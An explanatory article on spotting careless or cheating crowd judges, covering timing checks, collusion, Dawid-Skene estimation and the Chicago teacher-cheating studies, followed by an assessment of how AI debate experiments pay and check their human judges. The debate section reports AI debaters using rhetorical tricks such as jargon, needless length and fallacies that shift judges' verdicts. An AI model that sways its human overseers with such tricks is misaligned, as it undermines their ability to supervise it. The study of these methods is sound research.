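A 100-word chatbot answer takes 24 seconds to read at 250 words a minute, so a judge whose median time is six seconds per answer has probably not read most of them. But some people read a whole page before clicking anything, so their later judgements look instant, and an experienced judge may stop reading after finding an error in the first line. It is safer to compare a judge's median time per page with the times of the fastest careful people in a trial. A normal time is only weak evidence of careful work, because anyone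 can leave a page open while doing something else.

Honest judges give long runs of the same answer more often than people expect. If the correct answer is "yes" for half the items and the order is random, about 7% of honest judges who answer 81 items will give the same answer ten times in a row. That would be about five of the 74 judges in one version of the example job. If the correct answer is "no" for 90% of the items, long runs are routine. The organiser should shuffle the items and check whether the answers in the run were wrong.

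A judge who does much better on gold questions than on ordinary items may have recognised the gold questions. Ordinary items have no answer key, but the organiser can measure how often the judge agrees with other people who answered them. Careful judges with 90% accuracy agree with each other on 82% of two-option items, but someone who has the gold answers and flips a coin on the ordinary items agrees with them on only half of those items. Over 81 items, luck typically moves the agreement rate by four or five points, so a fall from 82% to 50% is easy to see. If the gold questions are easier than the ordinary items, every judge will show some gap, so only a gap much larger than other judges' gaps is suspicious.

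Two judges may also agree with each other too often. Song, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*, point out that two experts who are always right will always agree, so the organiser has to allow for accuracy. If the judges' accuracies are *p* and *q* and they work independently, their expected agreement on two-option items is

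*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

Two judges with accuracies of 90% and 85% who work independently should agree on 78% of items. Song and colleagues assume that a pair gives a shared answer on some fraction *h* of items and works independently on the rest, so the agreement rate is *h* + (1 − *h*) × 78%. If the two judges agree on 90% of their shared items, *h* is 0.12 ÷ 0.22, or about 55%. Because most pairs do not collude, the method sets *h* to zero unless the evidence of collusion is strong.

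Honest judges can exceed the expected rate too, if the same difficult items mislead them both. Shared mistakes that few other judges made are therefore better evidence than shared right answers. The check also requires enough shared items. In the example job, any two judges have about 214 items in common if eight judges do all the work, but only about two if 74 judges do it, which is far too few.

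The last sign is a sudden gain that later disappears. A judge who improved through practice should keep the gain when the organiser replaces the gold questions, while one who relied on leaked answers will lose it. Luck can produce the same pattern. A judge with 80% accuracy has a 7% chance of getting at least 19 of 20 gold questions right, and will probably do worse on the next 20.

### Estimating each judge's error rates

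Accuracy alone does not distinguish *bias*, a lean towards one answer, from *noise*, scattered mistakes in both directions. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the true answers. They were originally studying errors in patients' medical records.

Suppose half the chatbot answers contain an error, and three judges behave as follows:

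| Judge | Says "yes" when there is an error | Says "yes" when there is none | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| B | 98% | 58% | 70% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 70% |

B and C have the same accuracy, but B is biased and C is noisy. B reports errors far too readily, so a "yes" from B is weak evidence of an error. A "no" from B is right about 95% of the time, compared with only 70% for a "no" from C.

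Suppose A says "no" to an item while B and C say "yes". If there is an error, the chance of these three answers is 0.10 × 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.069. If there is none, it is 0.90 × 0.58 × 0.30 = 0.157. The chance of an error is therefore 0.069 ÷ (0.069 + 0.157), or about 30%, so "no" is the better answer even though the majority said "yes".

In a real job, the organiser doesn't have the table of error rates. A program estimates the rates and the answers together:

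1. It takes the majority vote as a provisional answer to each item.
2. It uses those answers to work out how often each judge says "yes" to items with an error and to items without one.
3. It uses these rates to recalculate the chance that each item contains an error, as in the example.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, giving uncertain items partial weight, until the numbers stop changing.

The method's advantage over a majority vote depends on the job. In simulations with three to seven judges per item, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that the method recovered six to seven percentage points more of the correct labels. The advantage fell to about three points when no judge was hostile. It rose to between nine and eleven points when judges missed positive items more often than they raised false alarms, a bias the method can correct.

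Methods of this type may help less in real jobs. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) found that, on average across its data sets, they were less accurate than a majority vote. It notes that organisers usually collect five or more labels per item from people they have already screened, which leaves few errors for a more sophisticated method to correct.

*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) names sparse data as the method's main weakness. A two-option task requires two error rates per judge, but a ten-point scale requires 90, and 81 answers from a judge are too few to estimate all of them reliably. It helps to pool the estimates of judges who behave alike and to include gold questions, whose answers the program can treat as fixed.

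### Why colluding judges mislead the method

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose two of the three judges on every item agree to submit the same random answer. Their answer always wins the majority vote, so step 1 takes it as correct. Step 2 then estimates that the colluders are always right and that the honest judge does no better than chance. Repeating the steps doesn't change these estimates. An organiser who dismissed the judge with the lowest estimated accuracy would therefore dismiss the honest one.

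Partial dependence between judges also makes their agreement weaker evidence. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, and two say "yes" while one says "no", the chance that "yes" is right is 80%. If the two "yes" answers came from the same chatbot, they amount to one opinion and the chance is only 50%. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give an example in which a method that assumes independence assigns a probability close to 1 to the wrong answer, even with the correct error rate for each judge. They also prove that adding more judges need not solve the problem. Their method, which estimates how judges' answers depend on one another, beat the standard methods on three real tasks. The judges in those tasks were AI models, but people who paste in a chatbot's output create the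 same dependence.

Researchers disagree about whether an organiser can find colluders from the answers alone. *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) reports that a program working without an answer key identified colluding groups fairly accurately in real and artificial data. But *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) argues that detecting collusion is impossible without some known answers.

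*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) describes a method that sorts judges into two groups by their patterns of agreement. The method needs either one trusted judge or an honest majority to tell which group is honest. A program can therefore find people whose answers are suspiciously alike, but showing whether they are cheating requires outside evidence, such as spot checks.

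### Cheating teachers in Chicago

The best-known example of this kind of detection comes from schools. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for teachers and administrators who had raised their students' scores on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam, for instance by altering answer sheets. They had every answer that Chicago students in grades three to seven gave on the test between 1993 and 2000, from more than 40,000 classes.

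They combined two indicators. The first was an unusually large gain in a class's scores followed by an unusually small gain or a fall the next year, since students do not keep knowledge they never had. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class's average gain from 0 to 1 against other classes in the same subject, grade and year, and calculated

(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)².

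Squaring gives extra weight to extreme results. A class at 0.95 one year and 0.05 the next scores 1.81, compared with 0.50 for a class in the middle both years.

The other indicator was a suspicious pattern of answers. It added up the squared ranks of four measures:

- the least likely block of identical answers to consecutive questions, given the students' past scores and backgrounds
- how closely the students' answers matched across the whole test
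- whether that matching was concentrated in a few questions
- whether students got hard questions right and easy ones wrong, compared with others who had the same total score

Either indicator can be high by chance or because of good teaching. In most classes, the two were almost unrelated, so a class with fairly odd answers was hardly more likely than any other to have a large gain that vanished. But among the classes with the oddest answers, such gains suddenly became much more common. Jacob and Levitt compared the number of classes high on both indicators with the number the rest of the data predicted. From the excess, they estimated that cheating occurred in 1% to 2% of classes on any one test, and in 4% to 5% on at least one of the four tests given each year.

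They left out one suspicious pattern. In many classes, nearly every student ended the test with a string of the same letter, probably because a teacher had filled in the blanks. But a teacher could claim to have told students to put "C" for any question they did not reach, which was sensible advice because the test had no penalty for guessing.

Cheating rose when low scores had consequences. From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students reached national norms in reading, and began to hold back students with low scores. In classes well below average, the rate of suspected cheating on a given test, normally 1.1%, rose by about 0.4 percentage points under the first policy and 0.65 under the second. It did not rise significantly in classes well above average, where the policies posed little threat. Suspected cheating was also 65% less common in mixed-grade classes,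 where a teacher would have had to alter two different tests.

The method missed a lot of cheating. When Jacob and Levitt changed six answers for half the students in a class, the method detected it less than 60% of the time. When they changed three answers for a quarter of the students, it detected the change only 4% of the time. The 4% to 5% estimate is therefore probably too low. When they simulated a good teacher who had also raised scores by six questions, the method wrongly flagged the class 2% of the time.

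### The Chicago retest

In spring 2002, the head of Chicago's schools let the economists Jacob and Levitt choose classes to retest. They used the latest score gains and the answer patterns, because the next year's scores did not exist yet. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes the results for 117 classes, which took a different version of the exam three to four weeks after the original. Specially trained staff ran the retest and guarded the answer sheets.

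The table shows the reading results. A typical student gains about 15 points a year.

| Classes | Gain on the original test | Change on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and a large gain | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers without a large gain | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Anonymous accusation | 26.2 | −6.8 |
| Large gain, normal answers | 20.6 | +0.5 |
| Random choice (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 |

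The comparison groups make the result convincing. Students had less reason to try hard on a retest that did not count, and classes with unusually large gains tend to fall back anyway. Both effects would also have lowered the scores of the classes with large gains but normal answers. Those classes held steady in reading and fell by only 3.3 points in maths, while the suspected classes fell by more than ten.

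Getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong predicted the largest falls in score on the retest. Identical blocks of answers were the most striking pattern, but they predicted these falls poorly. The organiser of a labelling job could look for judges who answer difficult gold questions correctly but miss ordinary items that nearly everyone else gets right.

Chicago looked for evidence beyond the statistics before punishing anyone. Staff investigated the 29 classes whose scores had fallen most, examining erasures on the answer sheets and visiting the schools. The district later began disciplinary action against a number of teachers, principals and other staff. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade in which it had disciplined anyone for cheating on this exam.

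### How many accusations would be false

Suppose 50 of 1,000 judges cheat, and a test catches 90% of the cheats but wrongly flags 5% of the honest judges. It flags 45 cheats and about 47 honest judges. Only 49% of these 92 flags are right, because honest judges outnumber cheats by 19 to 1. The table shows how the result changes with the number of cheats, and what happens if the organiser gives everyone flagged a second test that is equally accurate and independent of the first.

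| Cheats among 1,000 judges | Flags after one test | Share that are right | Flags after two tests | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 15% | 11 | 77% |
| 50 | 92 | 49% | 43 | 94% |
| 200 | 220 | 82% | 164 | 99% |

With 50 cheats, the second test clears all but two or three of the honest judges. It also misses about five more cheats, so the two tests together catch about 40 of the 50.

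The second test helps much less if honest judges fail it for the same reasons they fail the first. An honest judge who reads quickly and is flagged for a low median time will probably also have a low time per page. If half the honest judges who fail the first test also fail the second, only 63% of the judges who fail both are gaming the score. The second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence, as Jacob and Levitt did when they combined score changes with answer patterns.

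If the organiser acts whenever a judge shows even one sign, adding more signs means wrongly flagging more honest judges. With five independent signs that each wrongly flag 5% of them, 23% of honest judges will show at least one, or about 215 people in this example.

A retest like Chicago's is less useful in a labelling job, because a judge who had been guessing can work carefully on the retest, whereas a teacher could not give students knowledge they lacked. It is better to have an expert re-judge 20 of the ordinary items the judge has already answered. A pass mark of 14 fails 94% of coin-flippers and 9% of judges with 80% accuracy. If all 92 flagged judges were checked this way, about 46 would fail, and 91% of those would be cheats. This would take about 1,850 expert answers, so the organiser might begin with the judges whose answers most affect the result.

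### Choosing a response

An organiser can act on weak evidence if the response does little harm to an honest judge.

| Response | Evidence needed | Harm if the judge is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Give the answers less weight | An estimate of the judge's accuracy | Little or none to the judge |
| Check or retest | One sign | Some unpaid time, unless the organiser pays for it |
| Discard the answers | A sign and poor accuracy | None if the judge still gets paid |
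| Withhold a bonus | Failure to meet a standard announced in advance | Lost earnings |
| Dismiss the judge | Two independent kinds of evidence and a review by a person | Lost work and reputation |

Reweighting keeps whatever is useful in a poor judge's answers. If judges make independent mistakes equally often in both directions, the best weight for a judge with accuracy *p* is ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). That gives 2.20 for 90% accuracy, 0.85 for 70% and zero for 50%, which is no better than guessing, so one judge with 90% accuracy outweighs two with 70%. Simpler systems can fail to distinguish experts from mediocre judges. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* simulated a system that raised a judge's weight by a fixed step for each agreement with the consensus, up to a limit, and both groups typically ended up at the limit.

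Discarding answers costs more, because someone else has to redo the work. Replacing nine pages from each of 92 flagged judges costs about $830 at the example job's rates, and about half of that replaces honest work. Discarding answers can also bias the results towards the majority view if the organiser mainly removes judges who disagree with the majority. The organiser should write down the rule for discarding answers before looking at the results, and report how the conclusions change when the discarded answers are included.

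An organiser can discard someone's answers and still pay for them. Gadiraju and colleagues paid all 1,000 people in their survey, including those whose data they might not use. They also distinguish an untrustworthy worker, who gets a simple test question wrong, from a malicious one. Paying for rejected work loses a little money to cheats, but it avoids withholding pay from honest people on evidence that may be right only half the time.

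### Notice, reasons and appeals

Judges should know before they start what the organiser records, what counts as cheating and what the penalties may be. A judge who then loses pay or work should be told why, because only they can give an innocent explanation for what the data shows. They might read each page before clicking, for example, or use dictation software that makes their typing look pasted. Someone who did not make the original decision should hear any appeal, and should be able to see the items as well as the statistics. If the appeal succeeds, the organiser should pay what the judge lost and correct the rule that caused the mistake.

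The main argument against giving reasons is that they teach people how to avoid detection. In Jacob and Levitt's simulations, scattering the six changed answers instead of altering one block, as a teacher who knew about the block measure might do, cut the detection rate from nearly 60% to 34%. Scattering made little difference when the cheating was extreme, because nearly all of it was detected either way.

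Secrecy therefore has some value, but it protects weak tests more than strong ones. A judge who knows that experts re-judge a random tenth of the answers can only respond by answering carefully. The organiser can publish the kinds of evidence they use while keeping the exact thresholds and the unused gold questions secret. In an appeal, they can show the judge the disputed answers. A gold question revealed this way can't be reused, but that is a small loss compared with dismissing a good judge.

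Outsiders cannot tell how often reviewers are wrong if the reviewers must hide their reasons, as the rules for OpenAI's contractors require. Workers have responded by collecting their own information. On Turkopticon, which Lilly Irani and Six Silberman described in 2013, Mechanical Turk workers review the organisers who hire them, so an organiser who rejects work without explanation may find it harder to attract careful judges.

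The law may also limit how a platform can respond to gaming. The European Union's 2024 directive on platform work gave member states until 2 December 2026 to adopt rules under which only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons, and the worker can ask for a review.

People also object to being checked, even when the check is fair. Some Chicago principals resisted when officials retested many classes in their schools, and in a few cases principals and parents refused to allow it. Officials then limited how many classes they retested per school, which made it harder to find cheating by a school's administrators. Including some randomly chosen judges in every round of checks makes being checked less of an accusation and gives the organiser a comparison group.

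Constant monitoring is harder to justify than occasional checks. Keystroke records help to identify pasted text, as Veselovsky and colleagues found, and may also show that an honest judge wrote every word. But recording a judge's screen or camera feed can capture private messages and other people in the room, and collecting more data turns up more innocent oddities to explain. In Checco and colleagues' experiment, people who knew which questions were tests did no worse on the others, which is a reason to doubt that judges need to feel watched all the time. For most jobs, the answers, their order and the time spent on each page are enough to decide whose work to check. The organiser can collect more only for disputed cases, with the judge's knowledge.

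## Assessing a finished study: how AI debate experiments pay their judges

Researchers hope that when two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, lies are harder to defend than to expose. If so, people could use debates to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In most experiments, the AI argues for the right answer half the time.

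Most of the judges are crowd workers, and careless ones can distort the conclusions in either direction. If judges don't read closely, a useful kind of debate may look useless, and a rhetorical trick that works only on skimmers may look like a flaw in debate itself. A reader of such a study can start by checking what the judges were paid for and how much they could have earned with the least effort.

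### Four recent studies

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story. One AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless length, professional jargon or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

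The other three studies tested whether hearing both sides helps. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people answered questions about little-known scientific advances. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), judges of claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after consultancy.

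Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people hard questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Everyone could question a chatbot whose answers were right 75% of the time. Half the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-turn debate. Participants' accuracy was 71% overall, and reading the arguments made no significant difference.

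In earlier experiments by Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. The table covers only the newer studies, and it includes only the chatbot experiment from the last one.

| | Detective stories | Scientific advances | COVID-19 claims | Law, medicine and Lojban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
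| Base pay | $4.50 for about 15 minutes | Averages of £10.40 to £19.63 an hour, depending on the group | About $16 an hour for the screening survey; no rate listed for judging | £18.16 for about 65 minutes |
| Accuracy bonus | $0.50 for the right verdict | Unspecified bonuses "in some cases" | None listed | None for right answers; £6 for questioning that an AI could copy with better results |
| Feedback | In a practice round only | None described | None described | None described |
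| Attention and reading checks | Task quiz, minimum viewing times, one story question | One question about the topic, completion time | Replies of at least 50 characters, completion time | Comprehension questions, time per question |
| Exclusions | 31 of 400 | About 690 recruited, 507 kept | Incomplete and very fast sessions; no count | Fast or confused judges, whom the researchers replaced |
| Outside help | No rule described | Internet, chatbots and books forbidden | Judges had to rely on the AI's arguments | Forbidden |
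| Gaming reported | 29 read too fast, 2 failed the story question | No separate count | No separate count | One judge asked an outside source |

Only the detective study describes a bonus for each judge who gave the right answer. In the chatbot study, nobody earned the £6, and telling half the judges about it had no significant effect on their accuracy.

### What a 50-cent bonus is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that reading a detective debate carefully raises a judge's chance of a right verdict by 20 percentage points, a figure the study did not measure. With a $0.50 bonus for a right verdict, careful reading then adds 0.20 × $0.50 = $0.10 to the judge's expected pay. Base pay is half a cent a second, so that $0.10 covers 20 seconds of extra reading. The researchers had planned a $1 bonus, which would have raised this to 40 seconds, but halved it for budgetary reasons.

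Judging by their timers, the debates were roughly 610 to 830 words long. Reading one at 250 words a minute takes about two and a half to three and a third minutes, worth 73 cents to $1.00 at this wage. By the effort condition, a bonus would have to be about $3.70 to $5.00 to cover that time on its own.

The 20-point gain may also be too high. The published percentages imply that about 52% of verdicts were right, hardly better than a coin toss. If careful reading did not help people find the culprit, no accuracy bonus could have given them a reason to read carefully.

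The judges also had an incentive to protect their records on Prolific. The study admitted only people whose past work there had a 100% approval rate, and a single rejection could shut them out of similar studies. Avoiding a rejection could easily matter more to them than 10 cents, and may have led them to work carefully.

### What the timers and the story question add

Unlike the bonus, the timers take away part of the reward for skipping. Judges had to open the six speeches in order, wait for a countdown set at 600 words a minute, and mark each speech as read before opening the next. The countdowns totalled 61 to 83 seconds. Judges had to wait that long whether or not they read anything, so they lost nothing by using the time to read.

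An ordinary reader still needs another 85 to 116 seconds, worth 43 to 58 cents. Covering that time would take a bonus of about $2.10 to $2.90. The timers therefore reduce the necessary bonus by about 40%, but it is still far above 50 cents.

The researchers also dropped from the data the 29 people who read faster than 400 words a minute, including anyone who had clicked through as soon as each countdown ended. But a judge who waited 1.5 times as long as the countdown would have passed, even if they spent the time looking at their phone. Prolific lists all 400 submissions as approved, so the speed limit doesn't seem to have affected anyone's pay.

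For the story question, judges chose what had happened from four answers. For one story, the right answer was that a student had gone missing. Only two people failed. Someone who read just the opening speech would know the answer, and a quarter of those who read nothing would guess it. The question therefore tests whether a judge had some contact with the story, but not whether they weighed the arguments.

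A harder question would be about the rebuttals, such as which piece of evidence the second side disputed. It should have a definite answer that doesn't depend on who is guilty, so that people aren't excluded for being persuaded by the wrong side.

None of these checks would catch a judge who pasted the debate into a chatbot and waited before answering. The stories also came from a public collection of puzzles with published solutions, so a judge could have searched for the culprit. Accuracy of 52% suggests that few did so successfully.

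### Would higher pay have changed the results?

Judges offered only a small bonus may still have been careful. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Among raters without AI help, accuracy was 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The raters may already have been trying without the bonus, or they may have thought they couldn't reach 80%.

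Recchia and colleagues ran a second, much better-paid experiment. They paid 106 freelancers $17.50 for each of 48 questions, asked them to research each one online for about 20 minutes, and had them record their screens. The freelancers saw an AI's answer before they began, and some also got the AI's suggestions on what to check.

In a second wave, 39 of the freelancers could also earn $15 for each right answer on 45 of the questions. Those without the suggestions scored 74% in both waves. The researchers also changed the instructions between waves, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus. The AI's answers were right 75% of the time, so a judge who accepted all of them would have done as well without any research. At least one freelancer delegated the work to somebody else.

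Larger bonuses can also attract cheating. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which was not a debate study, people received £2.25 plus a bonus of up to £3 for doing well at tasks such as finding grammar errors. The researchers removed 35 of the 293 submissions for breaches such as trying to reach the solutions stored behind the web page. The study did not vary the bonus, so it cannot show whether the money prompted these attempts.

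Varying pay at random would test directly whether it matters. Raising the detective bonus to $2.90 for all 400 judges would have added about $500 to the $1,800 in base pay. Giving the larger bonus to a random half would have had an 80% chance of revealing a 14-point difference in accuracy. Testing whether better-paid judges resist the rhetorical tricks is harder. Even if the larger bonus removed the entire 8.6-point shift, a study of this size would detect the change only about a third of the time. Raising that to 80% would take around 1,300 judges.

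### Which findings would survive careless judging

None of the four studies directly measured how hard its judges worked, so the assessments below are inferences from the study designs and published figures.

Judges who answer at random pull every group's accuracy towards 50% and shrink the differences between groups. If 30% of judges guess, a true gain of ten points appears as seven, and the study needs about twice as many judges to detect it. A clear difference between comparable groups can still be reliable despite the guessing, but a finding of no difference may be wrong because guessing hid a real one. Shortcuts are more dangerous, because the same shortcut can produce different scores in different groups.

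In the main detective result, 67% of judges chose the first speaker's side when that speaker used a trick, compared with 50% when the second speaker used one. Random guessing would not have produced this gap, but its size is less certain. Guessers would make it too small, while skimmers who went by length or technical vocabulary could make it larger than it would be among careful readers. The result shows that tricks can sway judges who work under these conditions, but not how far they would sway well-paid experts.

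The same study's finding about speaking order is weaker. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Judges who stopped reading early and chose the first speaker would contribute to this pattern. Each of the four stories also had a fixed speaking order, so judges may have found two of the stories easier.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues also found that judges who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. But careful readers may be more likely to notice such evidence, and most of the judges who cited it had read one of the two easier stories. On one of those stories, judges who cited physical evidence did worse than those who gave other reasons. So the finding is not a good reason to expect that telling judges to look for physical evidence would help.

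In the COVID-19 study, the rise from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate is hard to explain by low effort. Judges who kept their first answer would have shown no gain, and guessers would have lowered the average. The ten-point advantage over consultancy, however, could partly reflect differences between the groups of judges. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancy sessions first, then chose 51 of those 68 judges for the debates, partly for their thoughtful engagement, so the debate group was more careful and had more practice.

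Shortcuts could widen the gap further. A judge who always accepts the consultant's answer is right half the time, while one who ignores the debate and keeps their first answer is right about 63% of the time. These shortcuts alone would give debate a 13-point advantage, even if judges learned nothing from it. The judges did better than blind acceptance. When the consultant disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 75% of the time if it was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong. A fair comparison would still assign judges to the two formats at random.

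The gain that Carro and colleagues found is weaker evidence than it looks, because the debate group started below 50%. If everyone in it had ignored the debate and guessed again, accuracy would have risen from 41% to about 50%. The final 57.6% is consistent with 53 right answers out of 92, and 92 coin tosses would land at least that far from 50% about one time in six. The judges' confidence is better evidence that they were paying attention. In the debate and deliberation groups, 61% of judges were right overall, compared with 75% of those who reported at least 85% confidence. Some of those confident judges may have known the answer already, but if everyone had been guessing, the confident judges should have been right no more often than the rest.

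The debate and consultancy groups also had different working conditions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the format. Pay averaged £16.93 an hour in the debate group and £11.48 in the consultancy group. Consultancy judges had to write questions to the AI, while debate judges read a finished transcript. Debate judges could have earned more per hour because the researchers offered more money, or because the judges rushed through a task with a fixed fee.

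In the chatbot study, low effort could have hidden a benefit from reading both sides. One exploratory finding looks more robust. When the chatbot was wrong, people who had read arguments for both answers were more accurate than those who had not. Lazy judges could produce this result by guessing when conflicting arguments left them unsure which answer to copy. But guessing would also have made them less accurate when the chatbot was right, and the researchers did not find such a drop.

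### What a report should disclose

A reader can check most of these explanations if the report includes the following:

- **Pay in each group.** The report should give the fee, the bonus and the median time separately, since an hourly average combines them. It should also say when judges learned about the bonus and whether excluded people received their pay.
- **How judges entered each group.** This includes any selection based on earlier performance, and whether the same people took part in several groups.
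- **Exclusions by reason and by group.** *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports 18 failed comprehension checks separately from its 35 integrity breaches. Carro and colleagues' drop from about 690 people to 507 combines failed checks, fast responses and random removals to balance the groups. A report should also show whether the main result changes when the excluded people are put back.
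- **People who left early.** In the detective study, 46 people returned the task and two ran out of time. If more people abandon one format than another, those who remain may differ in patience.
- **Reading times.** The report should show how long judges spent on each speech, and how many moved on as soon as the timer allowed.
- **The checks themselves.** Readers need the exact wording, the number of people who failed and the chance of passing by guessing.
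- **Rules on outside help.** These should cover search engines, chatbots and other people, with the number of known breaches and how the researchers looked for them.
- **Scores for simple shortcuts.** The report should say how accurate a judge would be by always choosing the first speaker, keeping their first answer or accepting the AI's answer.
- **Each judge's answers.** With names removed, these let other people repeat the analysis without the fastest judges.

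Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues have published their judges' responses, the debates and the full questionnaire. If the files include how long each judge spent on each speech, anyone can check whether the 8.6-point shift is larger among the judges who hurried.
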